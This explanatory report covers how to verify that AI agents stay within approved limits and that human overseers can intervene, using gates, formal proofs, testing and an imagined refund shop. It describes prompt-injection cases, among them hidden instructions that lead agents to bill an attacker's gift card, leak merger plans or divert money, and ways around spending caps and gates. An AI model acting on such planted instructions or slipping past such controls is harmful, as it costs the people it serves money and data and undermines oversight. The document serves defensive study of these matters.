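# Verifying that AI systems stay within approved limits and that human overseers can intervene

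## What has to be shown: limits on the system and the power to stop it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools. It can run commands, change records, send messages and make payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agents, characterises them by a combination of four properties: they operate with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals through plans and subgoals, interact with the world through tools, and can handle instructions that leave details open. Much of what an agent does therefore takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

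An organisation that lets an AI agent act on its behalf may have to show customers, auditors or a regulator that the agent stayed within its approved limits. These limits state in writing what the agent may do, to what, how much, when and on whose authority. The organisation may also have to show that the agent's overseers could have intervened if something had gone wrong, which the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make possible in high-risk systems. These are separate tasks, and organisations can easily present evidence for one as if it proved the other.

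### How a model's output becomes an action

The language model inside an agent cannot carry out anything on its own. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer lists the available tools and the required format for requests to each. The model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

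An imaginary online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent may refund up to €200 a case and €5,000 a day, and one supervisor is on call while it works. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the shop's software runs the query and returns the order details. The model then outputs a request to the refund tool, with an order number, an amount of €60 and a card to credit. Money moves only when the shop's software passes the instruction to a payment provider.

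An action gate is software that allows or refuses each action an agent requests before the action takes effect. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one that became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product intercepts traffic from the agent to its tools through its gateway, checks each request against written rules and logs every decision. The gate runs outside the agent's own code, so text that misleads the model does not alter the rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated shop in which an instruction hidden in a tool's output leads the agent to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate refuses the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not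 confirmed the exchange on a trusted screen. It would have refused even if the model had stated that the customer agreed.

The gate is also a convenient place to produce the audit log, the time-ordered record of what the agent asked to do, what the gate allowed and what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a signed and timestamped entry for every action, whether the gate allowed or blocked it. These entries identify who or what directly carried out an action more reliably than they identify the chain of people and systems that delegated it. In the shop, the log would show that the refund agent issued a payment, but perhaps not who had widened its permissions the week before.

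A gate can block only the operations that pass through it. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the developer's software usually learns of the operation after it has finished. A gate in the shop's own systems could not refuse such an operation, so the shop would have to leave the tool switched off to prevent it. This is one reason to evaluate the whole configuration, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) does: the model, the software around it, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Anything the shop shows about its refund agent holds for one configuration, so a new payment tool can invalidate it even if the model stays the same.

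People can be placed at several points on this path. With a permission prompt, the agent pauses until a person approves the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such approval steps in 15 production systems, most of which prompt for every command or every call to an outside service. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), by contrast, defines a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and positioned to monitor operations and intervene, without being a necessary link in each decision.

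*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the same distinction to argue that a person who must approve every output is a gate in the process, and that routine approval provides no oversight at all. That seems too strong for someone who reads each prompt carefully, though testers in the study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. *What UI Design Can Do* also separates synchronous oversight, where people watch live and can intervene at once, from asynchronous oversight, where they review periodically and correct later. The shop's supervisor does both, reviewing the log now and then and watching live only after an alert reaches her.

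### Two claims

The shop has to show that two claims are true. The *limits claim* is that every action that took effect in a given period was within the approved limits. The *intervention claim* is that if any action in that period had needed stopping, an overseer could have stopped it in time.

The claim that the system stayed within its limits covers every action that took effect during the period, so a single refund over the limit, such as one of €201, makes it false. Requests that the gate refused do not count against the claim, because they never took effect. A complete and truthful record of the period would settle whether the claim is true, provided that the limits are unambiguous.

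No such record can settle the intervention claim, which concerns what would have happened. A month in which nothing went wrong leaves it entirely open. The words "in time" amount to an inequality, with every interval counted from the agent's request or the step before:

*time to notice + time to judge + time to stop < time until the harm is done*

Suppose the payment provider sends out all refunds in one batch at 18:00, and the shop can cancel any of them until then. An alert reaches the supervisor within a minute. She then needs ten minutes to get to a computer, four to read the case and one to cancel, so sixteen in all. She can stop a wrong refund that the agent issued at 09:00, but not one issued at 17:50. The intervention claim therefore holds for most of the day but fails for refunds issued in the last few minutes before the batch goes out. The shop could close that gap by holding late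 refunds for the next day's batch, but not by training her better.

Neither claim implies the other. For example, the limits claim can be true on a day when the intervention claim is false. Suppose a group of fraudsters learns that a photograph of a broken appliance is enough to get a refund, and the agent pays 25 of them €200 each in one afternoon. Every payment is within the case limit, and the total is exactly €5,000. But the shop's software sends alerts only when the gate refuses something, so the supervisor doesn't find out until the next morning.

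Suppose instead that the gate compares each request with €200 and ignores earlier refunds on the same case. The agent breaks its limit by refunding €150 twice for one coffee machine. An alert about repeat refunds goes out, and the supervisor intervenes as she should, cancelling the second payment eleven minutes later, well before the batch.

In practice, each safeguard limits the losses when the other fails. If the gate works, the shop can lose at most €5,000 a day because a supervisor is absent. A supervisor who can cancel payments reduces the losses from a mistake in the gate's rules. Both claims still need to be shown separately, because when one safeguard fails, the shop depends on the other.

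### Exact and inexact limits

Some limits, such as those on amounts, recipients and opening hours, are exact. Software can determine from recorded facts whether an action falls within them, and competent people who apply them to the same facts will agree. Other limits require judgement. The shop's written policy might contain both kinds, and even the exact limits usually leave something for the author of the rule to settle.

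| Limit as written | What a gate could compare | What the author must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| At most €200 a case | The requested amount plus earlier refunds on the case | What counts as one case |
| At most €5,000 a day | The requested amount plus the day's earlier requests | A calendar day, or any 24 hours |
| Refund only the card that paid | The card in the request and the card on the order | What to do if the card has expired |
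| Refund only between 08:00 and 20:00 | The time of the request | The time zone |
| Refund only goods that arrived damaged | A damage report, if somebody has filed one | Whose report the shop trusts |
| Treat customers fairly | Nothing directly | What fairness requires in each case |

A limit can be mistranslated into a rule even when its meaning is plain. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, the company's open-source language for gate rules. The intended limit is that only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. The accompanying rule permits amounts *below* 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless. Cedar also refuses anything that no rule permits, so a forgotten permission leads to a refusal. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, but if the prohibition is forgotten, a broad permission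 that covers the action would let it through.

Limits on running totals are harder to enforce than caps on a single payment. An ordinary Cedar rule considers one request at a time and has no access to the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension whose rules can check an agent's history, but only within a single session, and the calling software supplies the session's identifier. The count restarts with each new session, so two sessions of the refund agent could each pay out €5,000 on the same day without breaking a rule meant as a daily limit.

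Parallel requests can also get past a spending cap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of three $2,000 transfers requested at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it finds none, and the gate allows all three. If it adds up requested transfers, the gate refuses the third. For the shop, thirty €200 refunds requested together could take €6,000 out of the account if the rule counts only completed refunds.

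*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that fixed rules in software could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements across three benchmarks for agents. This figure comes from an automated hazard analysis without expert judgement, so it may not carry over to the policies of working companies. Still, it is high enough that writing exact rules seems worth the effort.

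A finding of "no violations" has no meaning unless readers know which rules were checked, because the choice of rules can change the verdict on the same kind of behaviour. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to turn a written policy of 88 rules for a medical-records agent into gate rules. Hong and colleagues, who wrote the policy, had coded 23 of the 88 by hand. On ordinary tasks, their guarded agent violated none of the 23, whereas the wider rule set blocked 167 of 300 runs under the same condition. This does not show that all 167 runs were dangerous. The wider set blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, and a gate that refuses nearly every write would be of little use in a hospital.

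Mondl and colleagues also point out that their gate can refuse a tool call but cannot control what the agent says. Writing more rules would not change this. If the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to her money back, it treats her unfairly without making a tool call that the gate could refuse. Sankar and colleagues accordingly formalise only the part of each policy that a gate can enforce at the tools. In their tests on simulated customer service, a second AI model checked each episode for breaches of the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the gate and 5.6% with it, although the gated agents had executed no call that the formal rules forbid. The judging model makes errors, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a good part of the written policy lay outside the formal rules.

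An organisation can substitute exact rules for a limit like fairness. The shop might require that customers with the same fault in the same product get the same share of the price refunded. Such rules cover less than fairness does, and the shop should say so when it makes the limits claim. Alternatively, people can judge a sample of cases, but then the claim is only as strong as the agreement between them.

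### What an overseer needs in order to intervene

An overseer can intervene if she can notice a problem, judge it correctly, and stop or correct the system before the harm is done. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue from there that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

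A human overseer needs causal power, which is a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions. She also needs sufficient knowledge of the situation, which they call epistemic access, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would bring about. She needs self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. In their example, an overseer lacks it because supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and no competing interest gets in the way.

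The shop's supervisor could fall short on any one of these conditions while doing well on the rest. She might have a working cancel button but see only daily totals. Or she might see every case in full while her manager judges her on how quickly refunds go out. Some circumstances affect several conditions at once. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure reduces what an overseer can find out, and that it also takes away her causal power if she has only a split second to override. An overseer who is accountable for explaining her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report after every override, she may stop overriding.

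On their account, causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A supervisor whose stop button doesn't work is therefore not responsible for the loss she failed to prevent, even if preventing it was her job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations may hold overseers responsible for failures the overseers had no means to prevent.

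Their framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, extends the four conditions from the person to the arrangements around her. Its task layer contains the job, the AI system, any people who work with it and the organisation's rules for the job. An oversight layer above it has its own goals, staff, technology and rules. The two layers form a loop in which overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then see the effects of the intervention in what they monitor next.

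The oversight layer often needs several parts. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The 25-refund fraud shows why the shop might need more than its one supervisor. Each claim looks on its own like an honest complaint about a broken appliance. Someone who compares a day's claims could see the pattern, though perhaps only after the shop had paid the refunds.

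Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether she interprets it correctly. They divide intervention into the overseer's capability and the intervention's feasibility. Capability covers her authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with others. Feasibility covers whether the action is available, whether it addresses the risk, and how much effort, money and time it takes. A shop supervisor without permission to cancel refunds lacks capability, which her manager can fix quickly by granting permission. If the payment provider cannot recall a refund, cancelling is infeasible for everyone, and the shop needs a holding period or a different provider.

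The two papers treat interventions with serious drawbacks somewhat differently. For Sterz and colleagues, an unattractive option is still a real one, so a button that halts a whole production line gives its owner causal power. Gaube and colleagues count economic losses and reputational damage as part of feasibility, which is more useful for an organisation that has to produce evidence. A technical test can show that the shop's stop function halts all refunds, but not that the supervisor would use it over one odd-looking case in the busiest week of the year, with hundreds of customers waiting. Zhu and Cai similarly call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

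They also measure success differently. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A shop that has one serious incident every few years would wait a long time for that measurement, but it can check next week whether the supervisor has access to the case files and whether the cancel button works. However, all such conditions may look satisfied on paper while the harm continues. Sterz and colleagues add that effectiveness comes in degrees but leave open how much is enough. Someone in the shop will have to choose a figure, for instance that the supervisor must stop nine out of ten planted errors within sixteen minutes, because without one the intervention claim is too vague to test.

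### Proof and evidence

A proof, given its assumptions, holds for every case it covers, including cases that nobody has tried. Evidence raises or lowers confidence in a claim, and further evidence can reverse that change. For the intervention claim, proof can establish little beyond how the machinery behaves. An engineer might prove that once the supervisor presses stop, the gate refuses every later request. But the shop can learn only by observation and experiment whether the supervisor notices the problem, understands it and presses the button within sixteen minutes, because that depends on the person and the day.

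More can be proved about the claim that a system stays within its limits. Sankar and colleagues wrote their gate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and proved that every call the gate allows satisfies the formal meaning of the rules. In their tests, five language models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. The theorem covers every call the gate could receive, including those that did not come up in the tests.

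The theorem supports the limits claim only if the facts the gate reads match the real state of the accounts, every consequential action passes through the gate, and the rules express what the policy's writers meant. Sankar and colleagues include these conditions in their statement of the guarantee. Checking them again requires evidence, so someone has to inspect the database, trace the agent's access rights, and read the rules against the policy. If the refund agent still has a login to an old tool that issues store vouchers without going through the gate, it can give away as much credit as the tool allows, even though the theorem remains true.

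## Mathematical proof that an action cannot exceed a limit

A mathematical proof could show either that the model never requests a forbidden action or that the gate never lets one through, whatever the model requests. The gate is much easier to reason about because it is ordinary software with a few pages of rules, while the model is a neural network with billions of learned numbers.

### Proving a bound on a neural network

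A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple operations. A common one multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and replaces a negative result with zero. Take a single unit of this kind, with inputs a and b that both lie between 0 and 1:

*y = max(0, 2a − b)*

Here 2a lies between 0 and 2, and −b lies between −1 and 0, so 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. Replacing negative values with zero leaves y between 0 and 2. This proves the bound for every possible pair of inputs, with no need to test any of them.

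Passing ranges from layer to layer in this way always gives a true bound, but the bound can be too wide to be useful. Suppose the next layer computes z = y − 2a, and someone wants to prove that z never exceeds 1. The ranges alone allow z = 2, with y at 2 and a at 0. That combination cannot occur, because y reaches 2 only when a is 1, but the ranges don't show how y and a are related. Splitting the range of a at ½ recovers enough of this relationship to prove the limit. When a is at most ½, y is at most 1 and −2a is at most 0. When a is at least ½, y is at most 2 and −2a is at most −1. In both cases, z is at most 1.

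Neural-network verifiers do this on a large scale. The best ones carry linear formulas from layer to layer instead of bare ranges, and keep splitting the problem until they have proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that these methods again led the field's annual contest. The contest has grown since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, in which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

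The networks in the 2026 contest ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but a problem's difficulty depends as much on the range of inputs as on the network's size. For the largest network, an image classifier, the easiest problems let only a single pixel vary. A typical property is that no change of up to 1/255 in the brightness of any pixel alters the classification. Other problems concern whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, or whether networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions give suitable advice throughout a range of positions and speeds. In each case, someone has written formulas for a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs.

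Verification problems mostly use small versions of transformers, the type of network behind large language models. One set uses image transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, which its designers kept small so that they could be verified. Another set concerns text, including whether a chatbot detects that a user is asking if it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier takes 30 of them as input. The verifier examines only the classifier, so the proof does not cover the language model.

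Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner returned one wrong result and the fourth-placed tool returned 94. The last-placed tool returned 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a result may be wrong for the real network when a case is very close to the boundary. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

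### Why these proofs do not reach an agent's conduct

A language model accepts any text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model from outside may, in the worst case, have to try every one. Proof becomes feasible only if the permitted inputs have a structure that a formula can describe, and ordinary customer emails do not have one.

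Verifiers that analyse the network's internal computations avoid this enumeration, but they have made little progress on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on the attention computations in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for inputs close to five samples of text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Even a better verifier could not prove that the prediction is unaffected by synonyms in those cases, because the claim is false.

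The other obstacle is that somebody has to state the property to be proved, and larger computers would not remove it. "Never pay out more than €5,000 a day" is not a property of the refund agent's model, because whether a request for €60 breaks the limit depends on what the shop has already paid that day. The software that makes the payment can keep that total, so the limit is best proved for that software.

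### Proving what a gate will allow

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) traces the idea of such a gate to James Anderson's 1972 description of a reference monitor, a component that grants or denies every request for access in a computer system. Every access must go through the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and its builders must be able to show that it is correct. Computer scientists call the first requirement *complete mediation*. For an AI agent, it means that no action can take effect without passing through the gate.

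*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a reference monitor that treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language in which every query about a finite set of facts has exactly one answer. One rule blocks an email if it goes to an outsider, depends on an untrusted document and contains sensitive data. To apply this rule, FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, then traces those links back from the email. In a small trial without FORGE, an agent whose instructions forbade leaks sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five runs. With FORGE, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agent still sent every legitimate email.

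Developers can also analyse a rule set written in a formal language before anyone uses it. The refund agent's gate might have a Cedar rule that permits refunds of up to €200. To check whether the rules could ever permit more, an analyser turns them into a formula and gives it to a solver, a program that determines whether any values make the formula true. Here the formula requires an amount that is both at most 200 and greater than 200. No such amount exists, so the limit holds for every possible request.

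If a manager then adds a rule permitting any refund to customers with gold status, the same analysis finds a solution, such as a €900 refund to a gold customer, and the shop learns of the conflict before the agent does any damage. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes tools that do this analysis for Cedar. On eight example applications, each question took under 20 milliseconds to translate and under 40 to solve, and the answers pointed to possible mistakes in three of the eight. Torlak proved in Lean that the translation is faithful to Cedar's rules, but the proof assumes the solver is correct. The proof also covers a model of Cedar, while customers run a separate program written in Rust. AWS compares the two on large numbers of random inputs, so their agreement is tested rather than proved.

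Other systems rely more on enforcement than on prior analysis. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a transaction above some threshold. CaMeL restructures the agent so that each piece of data carries a record of what may be done with it. Progent has a language model write a new set of permissions for each task. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a company's written policy into fixed rules once, then checks every tool call without consulting a model.

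The table gives results for four of these systems. The FORGE, Progent and NOMOS figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads.

| System | Source of figures | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% and 0.9% | 83.7% and 62.5% |
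| NOMOS, banking tasks | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% and 0.0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| Progent, banking tasks | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% and 5.6% | 79.2% and 62.5% |
| CaMeL | Yu and colleagues, citing its developers | Down to zero for some models | 84% and 77% in its main configuration |

Only NOMOS and Progent ran on the same model and tasks, and with just 16 banking tasks, the difference between their completion rates could be due to chance. Even so, it is clear enough that gates stop nearly all of these attacks but also prevent the agent from finishing some legitimate work.

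In customer service, a gate can improve an agent's work. With FORGE, the share of airline tasks that three leading models completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a plausible reason. Without a gate, an agent may make a forbidden change that it cannot undo, and so fail the task. If a gate refuses the change, the records stay intact and the agent can try again.

### The daily limit

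The solver's proof that no refund exceeds €200 does not show that the shop stays within its other limit of €5,000 a day. The rule would permit 26 refunds of €200 in one day, for a total of €5,200. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same failure in purchasing, where an agent places several orders that are each below the approval threshold and nothing tracks the total.

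The gate therefore has to keep a running total. Let S be the total it has approved today, and let P be the amount the payment provider has actually paid out on today's approvals. Both start at zero. The gate handles requests one at a time, and for a request of x euros it checks that

*0 < x ≤ 200 and S + x ≤ 5,000*

If either check fails, the gate refuses the request and leaves S as it was. If both succeed, it adds x to S and only then instructs the provider to pay. The claim is that at every moment

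*P ≤ S ≤ 5,000*

The proof shows that P ≤ S ≤ 5,000 is an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step of a program. At the start of the day P and S are both 0, so the statement is true. Suppose it is true before some later step. A refusal changes neither number. An approval raises S to S + x, which the check has just shown to be at most 5,000, and leaves P unchanged. A payment raises P by an amount that S already includes, and because the provider pays each approved refund at most once, P cannot exceed S. The statement therefore holds after any number of steps. After 25 approved refunds of €200, S is 5,000 and the gate refuses the next request, however small.

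Small changes to the program would break the proof. If the gate accepted negative amounts, a "refund" of −€1,000 would let it approve another €1,000 of real refunds. If it instructed the provider before updating S, a crash between the two steps would leave a payment uncounted. If the shop ran two copies of the gate, each with its own total, they could approve €10,000 between them. Handling requests one at a time also closes the gap that lets thirty simultaneous refunds through. The same argument proves the limit of €200 a case if the gate keeps a separate total for each case.

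### A proof attached to each action

All of this convinces someone who can inspect the shop's gate, but the payment provider can't inspect it and has to trust the shop that the gate exists and is running. In June 2026, Gabbay proposed in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that an action should carry a proof of compliance that the recipient can check.

The proposal depends on translating a policy into arithmetic, with zero for true and any positive number for false. A requirement that two numbers be equal becomes the square of their difference. A requirement that a number be within a range becomes 0 if it is and 1 if it is not. "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, the shop may refund only the card that paid, and only within the daily limit. If the card numbers differ by 3 and the total is within the limit, the result is 3² + 0 = 9,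 so the refund breaks the policy. Addition works for "and" because no term is negative, so one failure cannot cancel another.

The operator fixes the policy, and a compiler turns it into a polynomial equation. The agent, or a program working for it, produces a short cryptographic proof that it has data that satisfies the equation. The recipient checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails. A false claim has only a very small probability of passing. The certificate contains the proof and identifies the policy, the compiler version, the action, the public data and the approved settings for checking.

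The recipient doesn't need to trust the agent or repeat its calculations, and in some versions it never sees the private data. The shop's payment provider would be well placed to check the certificates, because every refund already has to pass through it. It could refuse any refund without a valid certificate, so a forgotten login elsewhere in the shop would matter less.

But the certificate shows only that *some* private data satisfy the policy. If those data included the day's running total, a dishonest shop could supply a falsely low one. The provider would have to tie the total to something it trusts, such as a signed record or its own count. A provider with its own count can enforce a €5,000 limit by addition, without a certificate. Certificates seem more useful for policies that depend on information the recipient should not see, such as a customer's medical reason for cancelling a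 trip. Gabbay lists measuring the resources needed to produce the proofs, auditing the policies and checking the compiler as future work, so it is too early to say whether the method is fast enough for everyday payments.

### Other routes and false facts

The guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give for FORGE requires complete mediation and true facts, two of the conditions Sankar and colleagues set for theirs. Complete mediation is hard to achieve because a gate that checks every tool call may still miss what happens inside a tool. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tests attacks hidden in calls that look harmless. In one, the tool tries to delete a Linux system file that holds group passwords, but the gate checks only the call itself, which is permitted. Defences that judged the agent's visible steps could not stop such attacks without refusing most tool calls, and AgentSpec's fixed rules both missed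 attacks and blocked legitimate work. AgentBouncer moves the check down to the operating system, where programs request access to files and networks. This stops the deletion, but a language model makes the difficult decisions, so the results are measurements rather than proofs. In the paper's tests, 36 attacks still succeeded. AgentBouncer wrongly denied some operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, though only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result.

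The shop can make its gate more complete by giving the payment password only to the gate. An unexpected program inside a tool then cannot pay anyone.

Yu and colleagues' gate takes facts only from tool results and what the user has written, never from the agent's own statements. It still relies on the tool results being correct. If someone alters the card number in the order database, the gate approves a refund to the wrong card.

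Two wordings of a rule that look equivalent in a policy document can produce different results when a fact is missing. If the list of stolen cards fails to load, a system following the rule "Refuse if the card is on the stolen list" lets the refund through, while one following "Pay only if the card check came back clean" refuses it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for confirmations and authorisations.

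### Cheaper proofs and the right rule

Machine-checked proof used to be too laborious for most software because it required writing long proofs and finding invariants like P ≤ S ≤ 5,000. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that the leading AI models crossed a threshold in formal proof in late 2025. Such models suit the task because nobody has to trust their output. They can propose any number of proofs, and the proof checker rejects the wrong ones.

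In *ConVer* (2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, supplied what a verifier needed to prove 7 of 11 difficult programs correct, as many as specialists had managed by configuring the system by hand. The other four needed complicated invariants that spanned several procedures. AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write a neural-network verifier in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. A refund gate with a few running totals is much simpler than any of these programs, so the effort of proving one correct should no longer deter an organisation.

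A proof checker cannot check whether the theorem states the limit the shop needed. The invariant above counts refunds by the day of approval. The shop approves refunds until 20:00, but the provider's batch goes out at 18:00, so refunds approved after 18:00 on Monday leave with Tuesday's batch. If the agent approves €5,000 in that window and another €5,000 on Tuesday before the batch, €10,000 leaves the account at once, and the theorem is still true. Only the person who wrote "€5,000 a day" can say whether it was meant to limit approvals or protect the bank balance, and therefore whether the shop has broken its limit.

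This gap is more pressing when AI writes the rules, because AI can easily produce many of them. In the *NOMOS* study, a language model extracted 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy, and 29 of them could not work as written. In another domain, an instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the authentication tools. Simple automatic checks, which need only the rule and the list of tools, caught these errors.

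Other errors produce a rule that runs correctly but enforces the wrong condition. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead forbade sending a request while a bill was overdue, the only time one should be sent. The structural checks did not catch the error. A gate also cannot block harmful actions that the policy allows. In 8 of 288 attacks on the banking agent, the agent diverted money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy permitted.

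Mondl and colleagues address the problem with a loop in which one language model writes Cedar rules, Cedar's own tools reject the faulty ones, and another model judges whether the rest reflect the original instructions. No proof supports that judgement. Yu and colleagues instead replayed their rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. They found the mistake because the telecoms rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

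## Testing, and how much a clean test record supports

Whatever a proof does not cover needs to be tested by running the system on particular cases and looking at what it does, as in the replay that exposed the faulty telecoms rule. The refund agent's rule to refund only goods that arrived damaged needs such tests, because it depends on how the agent reads an email and a photograph. If the agent handles 3,000 test cases without a mistake, the shop still has to work out what that implies for the refunds it will pay next year.

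### Ordinary, adversarial and held-out tests

The shop can start by testing the agent on old, ordinary refund cases whose right answers it knows. It disconnects the payment provider first. It should count the honest customers the agent turns away as well as the undeserved refunds the agent approves, because an agent that refused everyone would never break the damage rule.

Ordinary test cases contain few serious attempts to deceive the system. In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make the system break its limits. Outsiders are useful because they don't share the developers' assumptions about how customers behave.

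The result depends heavily on how many tries the attackers get, and a fraudster who can email the shop every day gets more than one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes tests with Gray Swan, a company that builds adversarial evaluations. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

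Developers repair the failures that testers show them, so the old test no longer measures progress. If outsiders give the shop forty fraudulent emails that worked, the shop can train its agent to refuse those forty. A rerun would then give a perfect score even if a forty-first email still worked. Testers therefore hold back some attacks until after the repairs. This held-out test loses its value once the developer has studied the failures, and the public cannot easily check it because publishing the attacks would spoil them. OpenAI gets part of the same benefit by writing some tests after a model has finished training, so the model cannot have learned from them.

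### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the agent gets all of n test cases right. Let p be its true failure rate, meaning the chance that it fails on a case drawn at random. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest rate that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

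*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

With 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.1%. An agent that wrongly pays 10 refunds in every 10,000 would get through those cases without an error about one time in twenty, so the shop cannot rule out having such an agent. The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Calculating that probability would also require some prior view of how good the agent was likely to be.

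One failure in the 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 16 in 10,000. If the shop corrects the fault, it needs new cases before it can use the formula again. It has fitted the agent to the old ones, so rerunning them without a failure would not justify reporting 3,000 clean trials.

The limits claim requires much more than a low failure rate, because a single violation makes it false. Suppose the shop expects to handle 10,000 refunds next year and wants at least a 95% chance that none breaks the damage rule. The failure rate then has to be below about 1 in 195,000. To support that by testing alone, the shop would need about 584,000 clean cases, or 58 years of refunds at its current volume. The proof for the €5,000 limit took half a page and covers every request. That is a good reason for the shop to turn a limit into an exact rule wherever it can do so without changing the limit's meaning.

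### The automated check in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check and became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The check is an action gate in which another AI model judges, for example, whether the user wanted a particular file deleted, so the evidence that it works has to come from tests.

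Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design of an earlier version, in which some actions skip the checking model. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review the changes through version control. Users can also add narrow permissions, though auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The checking model reviews everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

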